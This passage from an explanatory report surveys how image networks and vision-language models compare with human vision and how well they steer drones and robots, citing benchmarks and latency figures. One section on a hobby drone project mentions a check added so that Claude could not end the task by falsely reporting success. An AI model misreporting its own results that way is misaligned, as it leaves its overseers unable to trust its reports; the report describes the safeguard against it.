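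King and colleagues also trained a small convolutional network on images with patches in matching colours. Its accuracy on other images with such patches rose from 61.6 to 65.7 per cent, while training with black patches raised it only to 62.3 per cent. As with noise, training helped most with the kind of cover it included.

An object can also affect how a network classifies other things in the picture. In *The Elephant in the Room* (Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos, 2018), researchers pasted an elephant into a photo of a living room and moved it around. A leading object detector sometimes missed the elephant and sometimes classified it as a chair. It also stopped detecting a cup and some books and reclassified a chair as a couch, although the elephant did not touch them.

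The researchers then pasted various objects into 29 photographs at many positions. By a fairly loose standard, the pasted object changed the detection of other objects at 20.6 per cent of positions, compared with 4.5 per cent where it covered none of them. Most of these changes therefore occurred when the pasted object partly covered another, though a distant object could still cause errors.

One reason is that detectors use pixels around an object as well as those in the object itself. In another test, a detector classified a partly visible cat as a zebra. The label changed to "cat" when the researchers blanked out everything except the cat, and then to "dog" when they added random noise well away from the cat.

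Rosenfeld and colleagues did not test people, though few people would miss an elephant in a living room. The pasted objects had unnaturally sharp edges, and some combinations of objects may never have appeared in the networks' training data. Unfamiliar combinations can't fully explain the errors, because similar ones occurred when the researchers copied an object to another place in the same photograph.

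In Quanta Magazine's *Machine Learning Confronts the Elephant in the Room*, John Tsotsos said that people notice when a scene is confusing and look again, whereas most networks process an image in one direction and give an answer. The later results with rotated objects partly support this, since people lost much of their advantage when they had no time for further processing. They do not show that a second look would fix the detectors' errors.

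### Judging which things belong together

People know more about an object than its name. Even someone who has never seen a particular lizard knows that it is an animal and may run. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024) is a study of this broader knowledge. *Nature* published a later version in November 2025.

*Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025) describes an experiment in which people and networks picked the odd one out of three images. Given a fox, a cat and a starfish, most people chose the starfish, but most networks chose the cat. Lampinen and Greff say this was because the networks relied more on background colour and texture.

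An existing collection contains millions of such judgements by people, but they cover only a few thousand images. A large network trained directly on so few images would fit them too closely and lose skills it had already learned. The researchers therefore left a large network unchanged and trained a small additional part on the human judgements. They used this "teacher" to produce millions of artificial judgements about a million other images, then trained further networks on those judgements.

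| Images compared | Networks before | Networks after | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| From broadly different categories | 36–57% | 66–69% | 61.9% |
| From within one category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 65.9% |
| On either side of a category boundary | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89.2% |

The figures for networks are how often they chose the same image as most people did. Guessing would score 33 per cent. A network can score higher than the rate at which people agree with each other, because individuals often differ from the majority. Before the extra training, the networks were weakest at comparing broadly different things. One network's internal description of lizards was close to its descriptions of some plants and fruit, probably because the images had similar textures, colours or backgrounds. After the training, it was closer to the network's descriptions of other animals.

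Networks trained on imitated human judgements also classified unfamiliar images better, a more interesting result than the expected closer agreement with people. On ImageNet-A, a collection of natural photographs that networks tend to misclassify, one network's accuracy rose by 9.5 percentage points. Muttenthaler and colleagues describe this as a 1.6-fold improvement, which implies a rise from about 16 to 25 per cent, with about three photographs in four still misclassified.

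Grouping a lizard with animals instead of plants is a first step towards expecting it to move. But neither this test nor the other experiments described here asked people or networks what would happen next. An image classifier could not answer, because it outputs only a category. Engineers have to add expected behaviour separately, as they did in RA-Nav, where the drone's software marked corners from which a person might emerge. So classifiers, at least, still differ from people in predicting behaviour, but these studies do not measure by how much. The evidence about people is also informal. For example, a householder in Michigan expected a delivery drone to rise into an overhead wire.

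### Whether similar scores mean similar processing

Two observers can have the same accuracy and fail on completely different images. Researchers measure this with error consistency, which compares how often two observers agree (both right or both wrong) with how often they would agree by chance:

error consistency = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose a person and a network each classify 90 of 100 images correctly. If their errors are unrelated, they will both be right on about 81 images and both wrong on about one, an expected agreement of 82 per cent. If they share five of their ten errors, they agree on 90 images, and the error consistency is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44, rising to 1 if they share all ten.

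In the 2021 study, Geirhos and colleagues found that most networks, whatever their design, failed on much the same images, while people failed on different ones. On sketches, a few networks with very large training sets, including CLIP, which learned from 400 million images with text, made errors more like people's than like those of standard networks. Across all 17 sets of images, however, people still agreed with one another considerably more than with any network. On the 12 sets where networks beat people, the more accurate networks did not make more human-like errors. Ollikka and colleagues likewise found that people given very little viewing time scored close to the networks but made different mistakes.

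*Do machines see like humans?* (Geirhos, 2022) compares attempts to copy the brain with early flying machines that flapped their wings. Aircraft succeeded without copying birds so closely, and the networks with the most human-like errors in the 2021 study were not especially similar to brains. Together, these points are a good argument against requiring human-like processing in a drone that flies well.

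The pattern of errors still matters to a remote pilot, who expects trouble in fog but has little reason to expect it in a frame that looks clear. Shared errors also make a second network less useful as a backup. If two networks each miss 10 per cent of obstacles and their errors are independent, both will miss a given obstacle 1 per cent of the time. If they miss the same obstacles, the second network adds nothing. Alcorn and colleagues found that two ImageNet networks failed on more than 99 per cent of the poses that a third had misclassified.

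The choice of test images can make people and networks seem to process images differently. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020) discusses a 2016 experiment in which researchers cropped or blurred photographs step by step until most people could no longer recognise the objects in them. At the last step, recognition fell by an average of 71 percentage points among people but only 14 among computer vision algorithms. The researchers concluded that people use features that the algorithms lack. But in a later study, where a machine selected the images, the drop was fairly large for the network and small for people. The sharp drop among people in the 2016 experiment was therefore partly a result of selecting images at the limit of human recognition.

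The same caution applies to collections such as ImageNet-A, whose photographs were chosen because networks fail on them. People will look better than networks on such photographs, so a fair test would also include photographs that people find hard.

### A childhood of looking and a billion photographs

Like the networks that succeeded after training on large sets, people have had a lot of visual experience. As a rough estimate, a person's eyes settle on a new point three times a second, which adds up to about 150,000 views in a 14-hour waking day, or 550 million in ten years. ImageNet's 1.3 million photographs correspond to less than nine days of human viewing, and the 940 million images behind the largest training set in the 2021 study correspond to about 17 years. By this measure, the earlier comparisons were the unequal ones, because they matched adults against networks with very little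 visual experience.

Children's visual experience differs from networks' training images in kind as well as quantity. Most of a child's views show the same few rooms and people, and hardly any come with a label. But a child who walks around a chair sees it from many angles, in changing light and partly behind a table, and knows that it is the same chair. Most photographs on the internet show an object once, usually from a typical angle. This difference might explain some of the human advantage in recognizing objects in unusual poses, though the experiments do not test it.

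Adding odd angles to the training images may not be enough. Alcorn and colleagues retrained a network on difficult poses of their 30 objects, and it still did poorly on other objects from the same categories. Muttenthaler and colleagues found that networks trained on Ecoset, an image collection designed to reflect what matters to people in daily life, had severe difficulty matching human judgements of similarity.

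People can also recognise objects under conditions they have never experienced. Geirhos and colleagues point out in the 2018 study that someone who has never been in a shower of confetti can still recognise things at a carnival. Many of the artificial distortions in the test were also new to their participants, although everyday experience of rain, dusk and dirty windows may have helped prepare them.

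It is harder to know which kinds of image a network was trained on when its training set contains hundreds of millions of them. Geirhos and colleagues think CLIP's training set is unlikely to have included many of the exact distortions in the 2021 tests, but likely to have included more greyscale and low-contrast pictures than a standard network's. CLIP's high scores may therefore come partly from better generalisation and partly from a wider range of training images. To separate the two, researchers would need to search the training images for each condition before testing the network on it, which is difficult when a company keeps the collection private.

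## Vision-language models that steer drones and robots

An image classifier can only label a crane. A vision-language model can also answer questions about the picture, so if asked, it can warn that the crane may soon go up. The MIT system Flex used such a model only for its visual features, but other researchers have let the model choose where a drone or robot goes.

By late 2026, the best of these models usually recognised the object they had to find. They were worse at judging exactly where it was, and most took seconds to answer, which is too slow for fast flight.

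### Two ways to connect a model to a robot

The simplest way to steer a drone with a vision-language model is to send a general model a camera frame and an instruction, and have it return a command. In *See, Point, Fly* (2025), the model picks a pixel and a rough distance, and ordinary geometry converts these into a movement. Suppose the camera image is 640 pixels wide and covers 90 degrees, and the model picks a point 160 pixels right of the centre. That point lies arctan(160/320), or about 27 degrees, to the right. If the model estimates the distance as 5 metres, the drone flies 4.5 metres forward and 2.2 metres to the right. The model needs no training on drones because it can already point to things in pictures.

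A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a vision-language model trained further to output robot movements. Google trained the first, RT-2, on 130,000 robot demonstrations, according to Understanding Robots' *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*. For each image and instruction, RT-2 outputs numbers for the position and rotation of the robot's gripper. Most VLAs are much smaller than general models and therefore faster. For example, π0 takes 73 milliseconds to produce one second of movement. But smaller models store less information about the world and may perform worse in new settings.

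In mid-2026, vision-language-action models (VLAs) were far ahead of general models at handling objects. In *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), general models moved a simulated robot arm directly, and the best completed 5.5 per cent of the tasks. A VLA called MolmoAct scored 86 per cent on the same collection of tasks.

The evaluator Robocurve told Understanding Robots that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September, succeeded at putting a block in a bowl 95 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Astra also briefly led the robotics benchmark RoboDojo, but Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* found that its lead came from tasks that needed knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to form the largest possible number. Astra struggled with precise movements, which the best specialised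 models handled better.

### What a two-second answer costs

A drone keeps moving while a model computes its answer. At 10 metres per second, the drone flies 20 metres while it waits for a two-second answer. If a branch comes into view just after the camera takes a frame, the model will finish processing that frame before it starts on the next, so the drone may fly for nearly four seconds, or almost 40 metres, before it reacts.

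Suppose a drone can detect a branch 20 metres ahead and brake at 5 metres per second squared. Its highest safe speed is 13.7 metres per second if the delay before braking is a tenth of a second, 7.3 if it is two seconds and 4.5 if it is four, using the same stopping-distance formula as for a car in fog.

For this reason, a fast controller usually runs underneath the model. The model chooses a destination every few seconds, while the controller keeps the drone stable and steers it around obstacles many times a second. Legged robots need such a controller even to stay upright. Berman and colleagues estimate that balancing one in real time would take about 83 commands a second, but the general models produced 0.2 to 0.4. *OnFly* (2026) attributes unstable decisions in earlier drone systems partly to using one model for both flying and checking progress, which need to run at very different speeds.

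The controller can act only on what the model sends it. If the controller accepts only a destination, the drone may still climb into a cable, even when the model has seen a utility pole and correctly inferred that the cable is there. The model also needs a way to mark areas the drone must not enter.

Some judgments don't need to be fast, though. The crane in Tolleson was on site for about two hours before workers erected it, so a model that took a minute to flag it in a photograph would have been quick enough.

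### Ten models as drone pilots

*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs as Generalist Vision-Language-Action Agents for Drone Control* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, each as the sole controller of a simulated drone. Each flight began with an instruction such as "go to the white car". At each step, the model could fly towards a point in the image, turn, stop to think, or declare that it had arrived. A flight succeeded only if the model declared arrival while the drone was near the target and had it in view.

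| Model | Delay per step | Flight in that time at 10 m/s | Success, still targets | Success, moving targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 3.5 s | 35 m | 78% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.9 s | 29 m | 53% | 40% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 2 | 2.0 s | 20 m | 55% | 60% |
| GPT-5 | 1.4 s | 14 m | 46% | 64% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1.0 s | 10 m | 53% | 26% |
| Cosmos3-Edge-2B, fine-tuned | 0.6 s | 6 m | 35% | 28% |

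Each percentage covers 80 flights. Gemini 3.7 Flash was clearly the best with still targets but lost about a third of its success rate when the targets moved. GPT-5 and Gemini Robotics-ER 2 answered sooner and did better with moving targets. Park and colleagues attribute these differences to delay, which fits the first four models in the table. But Qwen3.5-27B answered in one second and still did badly with moving targets, so a quick answer is not enough. Pausing the simulator until each model answered would test the explanation directly.

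Some small models failed instead because they often didn't declare that they had arrived. Qwen3.5-9B got the drone close enough in 63 per cent of flights but succeeded in only 21 per cent, mainly for this reason. The researchers fine-tuned Cosmos3-Edge-2B, the fastest model, on artificial examples made from public photographs with measured distances. Its success rate rose from 0 to 31 per cent, and on a real drone it outperformed the much larger models.

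Another experiment supports dividing the work between a slow planner and faster pilots. Four drones had to search for signs or number plates. Gemini Robotics-ER 2 succeeded in 16 of 30 missions when it controlled all four drones at once, and in 23 when one copy gave orders and four others each flew a drone. Thirty missions is a small sample, but the other general models also did better when they only gave orders. Their results are harder to interpret because Gemini Robotics-ER 2 flew the drones for all of them and was a better pilot than most of them.

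VLAs small enough to run on a drone largely avoid the delay. *OpenFlyV2* (Liu, You and colleagues, 2026) describes one that runs on the drone's own computer and plans 12 waypoints at a time, ten times a second. At 10 metres per second, the drone would fly one metre between plans. But the model succeeded in only 48 per cent of real flights without training on the test sites.

### One builder's experiment with Claude

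*I gave Claude a $100 drone and some instructions* (Gorpynich, 5 December 2026) describes a hobby project with a Ryze Tello, a small drone with a forward camera and a height sensor but no obstacle sensors. Claude had to find a particular picture on the wall of a room and move the drone until the picture was centred in the camera's view.

Claude took 5.6 seconds to choose each move. Including the time to fetch and process the image, a little over six seconds passed between capturing the frame and choosing the move, and the move itself took two or three more. That delay is acceptable for a drone hovering in a quiet room, but a drone flying at 10 metres per second would travel about 60 metres between the frame and the decision.

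Gorpynich wrote a program that checked each of Claude's commands before it reached the drone and blocked any move that would end within 35 centimetres of a detected obstacle. A separate neural network used the camera image to estimate the distances in about a tenth of a second. Another check compared the camera's view with the reference picture, so Claude could not end the task by wrongly reporting success. The program also never repeated a movement command automatically, because the drone might have moved twice.

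These are sensible safeguards, but the collision check works only for obstacles that the distance network detects. It could miss a thin cable, or a person who walked into the drone's path after the camera took the frame. Gorpynich's account shows that one person can build such a system cheaply. Gorpynich posted two videos but no success rate or list of errors, so it is unclear how reliably the system flies.

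### Writing the controller in advance

A general model can avoid some of the delay by writing a program that steers the robot, because the program reacts at the speed of ordinary software. Andon Labs built a test called Drone-Bench around this idea. Its developers explain in *should we be worried about how good ai is getting at coding* that commands such as "go forward 3m" made the drone far too slow to follow anyone, and that models were bad at choosing them.

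In Drone-Bench, a drone has to find a particular person in an office and follow them. The benchmark splits this into five tasks: building a map from video, locating the drone on it, flying between rooms, detecting the person and following them. A model passes a task if its program does at least as well as one that Andon Labs' staff wrote with the help of coding agents.

Anthropic's *Project Pilot* reports that Claude Fable 5 did best of the 15 models tested by mid-2026. Over ten runs, it passed every task at least once except mapping, but it averaged only three passes per run. On the real drone, its program followed a person more closely than the reference program did. But errors in its map carried over into navigation, and the drone flew at a wall that the program had classified as a doorway, a mistake that better recognition of people would not have prevented. Bloj (2026) reports in *Le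 dernier modèle d’OpenAI peut opérer un drone pour «surveiller» des individus* that in September GPT-6 Astra became the first model to pass the benchmark. Anthropic notes that the drones flew slowly and that the test covered only one office layout.

*Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) included more changes of scene in its test. Nine models wrote and ran code to control a simulated humanoid robot, while a separate controller kept it balanced. The models practised each of ten tasks five times and could keep their notes and code, then attempted each task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts.

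OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 61 successes in 100 attempts. Claude Fable 5.2 came second with 43. Astra succeeded every time at playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus, fitting a part onto a cart and walking to a goal, which accounts for 40 of its 61 successes. None of the nine models ever got all the laundry into the washing machine, and together they got only five dishes into the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts.

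All nine models reached the goal in every walking test, so new rooms and new light evidently didn't stop the robot from finding its way. Grasping was the main difficulty. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that whenever a model got a box onto a shelf, the robot had pressed it between its palms without closing its fingers. Artificial Analysis did not compare the new scenes with unchanged ones, so the 61 per cent figure doesn't show how much the changes reduced performance.

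Better control software can help even if the model stays the same. In a separate Robocurve experiment, Astra tried to stand three bottles upright using real robot arms and succeeded in five of ten attempts. After Robocurve let it adjust the arms' speed and send several commands at once, it succeeded in all ten, and the median time fell from 16.6 to 4 minutes.

### Changed light and moved cameras

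To measure the effect of a change, researchers have to alter one thing at a time. The best evidence from such tests comes from simulated robot arms. LIBERO, the set of simulated tasks on which MolmoAct scored 86 per cent, includes putting a plate on a stove. *See What Matters* (2026) describes LIBERO scores as highly saturated, meaning that most current models do so well that the test barely separates them.

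*LIBERO-Plus* (2025) repeats the tasks with controlled changes, in 10,030 variants according to *DIVA* (2026). Lighting variants change the light's brightness, direction, colour or shadows, and layout variants add distracting objects or move the target. Under the standard rules, a model trains only on the original scenes and attempts each variant once.

The table shows five of the seven kinds of change. OpenVLA-OFT, a VLA from 2025, scored about 97 per cent on the unaltered tasks, so the third column shows roughly how much each change lowered its score.

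| What changed | OpenVLA-OFT (2025) | Drop from 97% | MCF-Proto (May 2026) | ΔWAM (October 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 93.3% | 4 points | 93.3% | 94.1% |
| Light | 88.7% | 8 points | 98.3% | 86.8% |
| Object layout | 74.2% | 23 points | 82.1% | 58.4% |
| Camera view | 56.4% | 41 points | 69.7% | 60.9% |
| Arm's starting pose | 31.9% | 65 points | 66.0% | 96.2% |

The MCF-Proto results come from *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) and the last column from *ΔWAM* (2026).

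Changes in appearance now lower these models' success rates much less than most changes in geometry do. OpenVLA, which OpenVLA-OFT improved on, succeeded in only 8.1 per cent of the variants with changed light, but by May 2026 MCF-Proto succeeded in nearly all of them. Progress on geometry has been uneven. ΔWAM almost eliminated the problem of an unfamiliar starting pose but did worse than OpenVLA-OFT with new layouts.

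A small camera movement can cause a large error. Turning a camera by 5 degrees makes an object one metre away shift in the image as if it had moved about 9 centimetres. The gripper on this kind of arm opens only about 8 centimetres, so a model that has learned to reach for a certain place in the image will miss. MCF-Proto describes movements relative to the current view instead of fixed directions in the room, which may be why it works better when the camera moves. MonoRace's team faced a similar problem when crashes shifted the drone's camera.

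ΔWAM's reported overall success rate of 87.8 per cent doesn't match its scores for the separate changes, so its results should be treated with some caution. If the tests used the standard number of variants, the overall rate could be at most 83.4 per cent, even with a perfect score for sensor noise. The tests also used a simulated arm at a table, so they don't show how a drone would cope with glare on its lens or a sudden move from a dark hall into sunlight.

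### Describing a scene and acting on it

A model's knowledge of the world can make its descriptions less accurate. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) tested five models on pictures of birds with three legs and mammals with five. The models counted the legs correctly 2.12 per cent of the time, and 94 per cent of their wrong answers gave the animal's usual number. This resembles the shortcuts of image classifiers, since answering "four" for every dog is almost always right on ordinary photographs.

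Newer models may do much better, so this result is not evidence of how well the models of late 2026 perform. But it shows a risk of relying on expectation. The same kind of knowledge that would lead a model to expect a cable between a pole and a house could also lead it to report a normal scene when something unusual is there.

A model can also describe an object correctly and still collide with it. Berman and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 steer a real robot dog using camera images with a cross drawn at the centre. The model recognised a small bin directly ahead but judged that it was left of the cross and therefore out of the way, and walked the robot into it. The robot caught a leg in the bin and dragged it for a couple of metres. Grok 4.1 Fast recognised its target table in the reflection on a glass door and steered the robot towards the glass until the researchers stopped it.

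Simulated tests suggest that models often needed measurements more than better pictures. A tool that gave Claude Mythos Preview the distance to any point it selected in the image raised the model's success rate on ten robot-arm tasks from 6 to 32 per cent. Adding a full depth map made little difference.

Even a correct warning may not lead to the right action. In an extra test by Artificial Analysis, seven of the nine models broke a dish at least once, even though their instructions included a warning that it was fragile.

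de Curtò, Plasencia and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Grounding in Zero-Shot Vision-Language Control*, found a way to check whether a model's commands depend on what the camera shows. They gave six small models pictures of a simulated road from above, along with mirror images in which left and right were exchanged. A model that steers by the picture should also exchange its "left" and "right" commands. The best model did so correctly in only 13 per cent of cases. The pictures contained enough information, because a simple hand-written program measured the gap to the vehicle ahead to within 9 centimetres and always exchanged the commands.

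The driving results alone would have hidden this failure. One model, Qwen3.5-9B, crashed in only one of 12 simulated drives, but it chose "slow" in 308 of 310 decisions. In a separate set of drives, a rule that always slowed down without using any image crashed in 3 per cent. A scripted controller that knew every vehicle's exact position crashed in 37.5 per cent, partly because it drove faster.

Two of the six models were still good at judging whether the vehicle ahead was dangerously close. De Curtò and colleagues combined these two models' answers for each picture and its mirror image, and got the right result for 95.6 per cent of 272 new pictures. They recommend using current models to warn of hazards while ordinary software does the steering. The six models had only about 7 to 12 billion parameters, so a larger model such as Astra might pass the mirror test.
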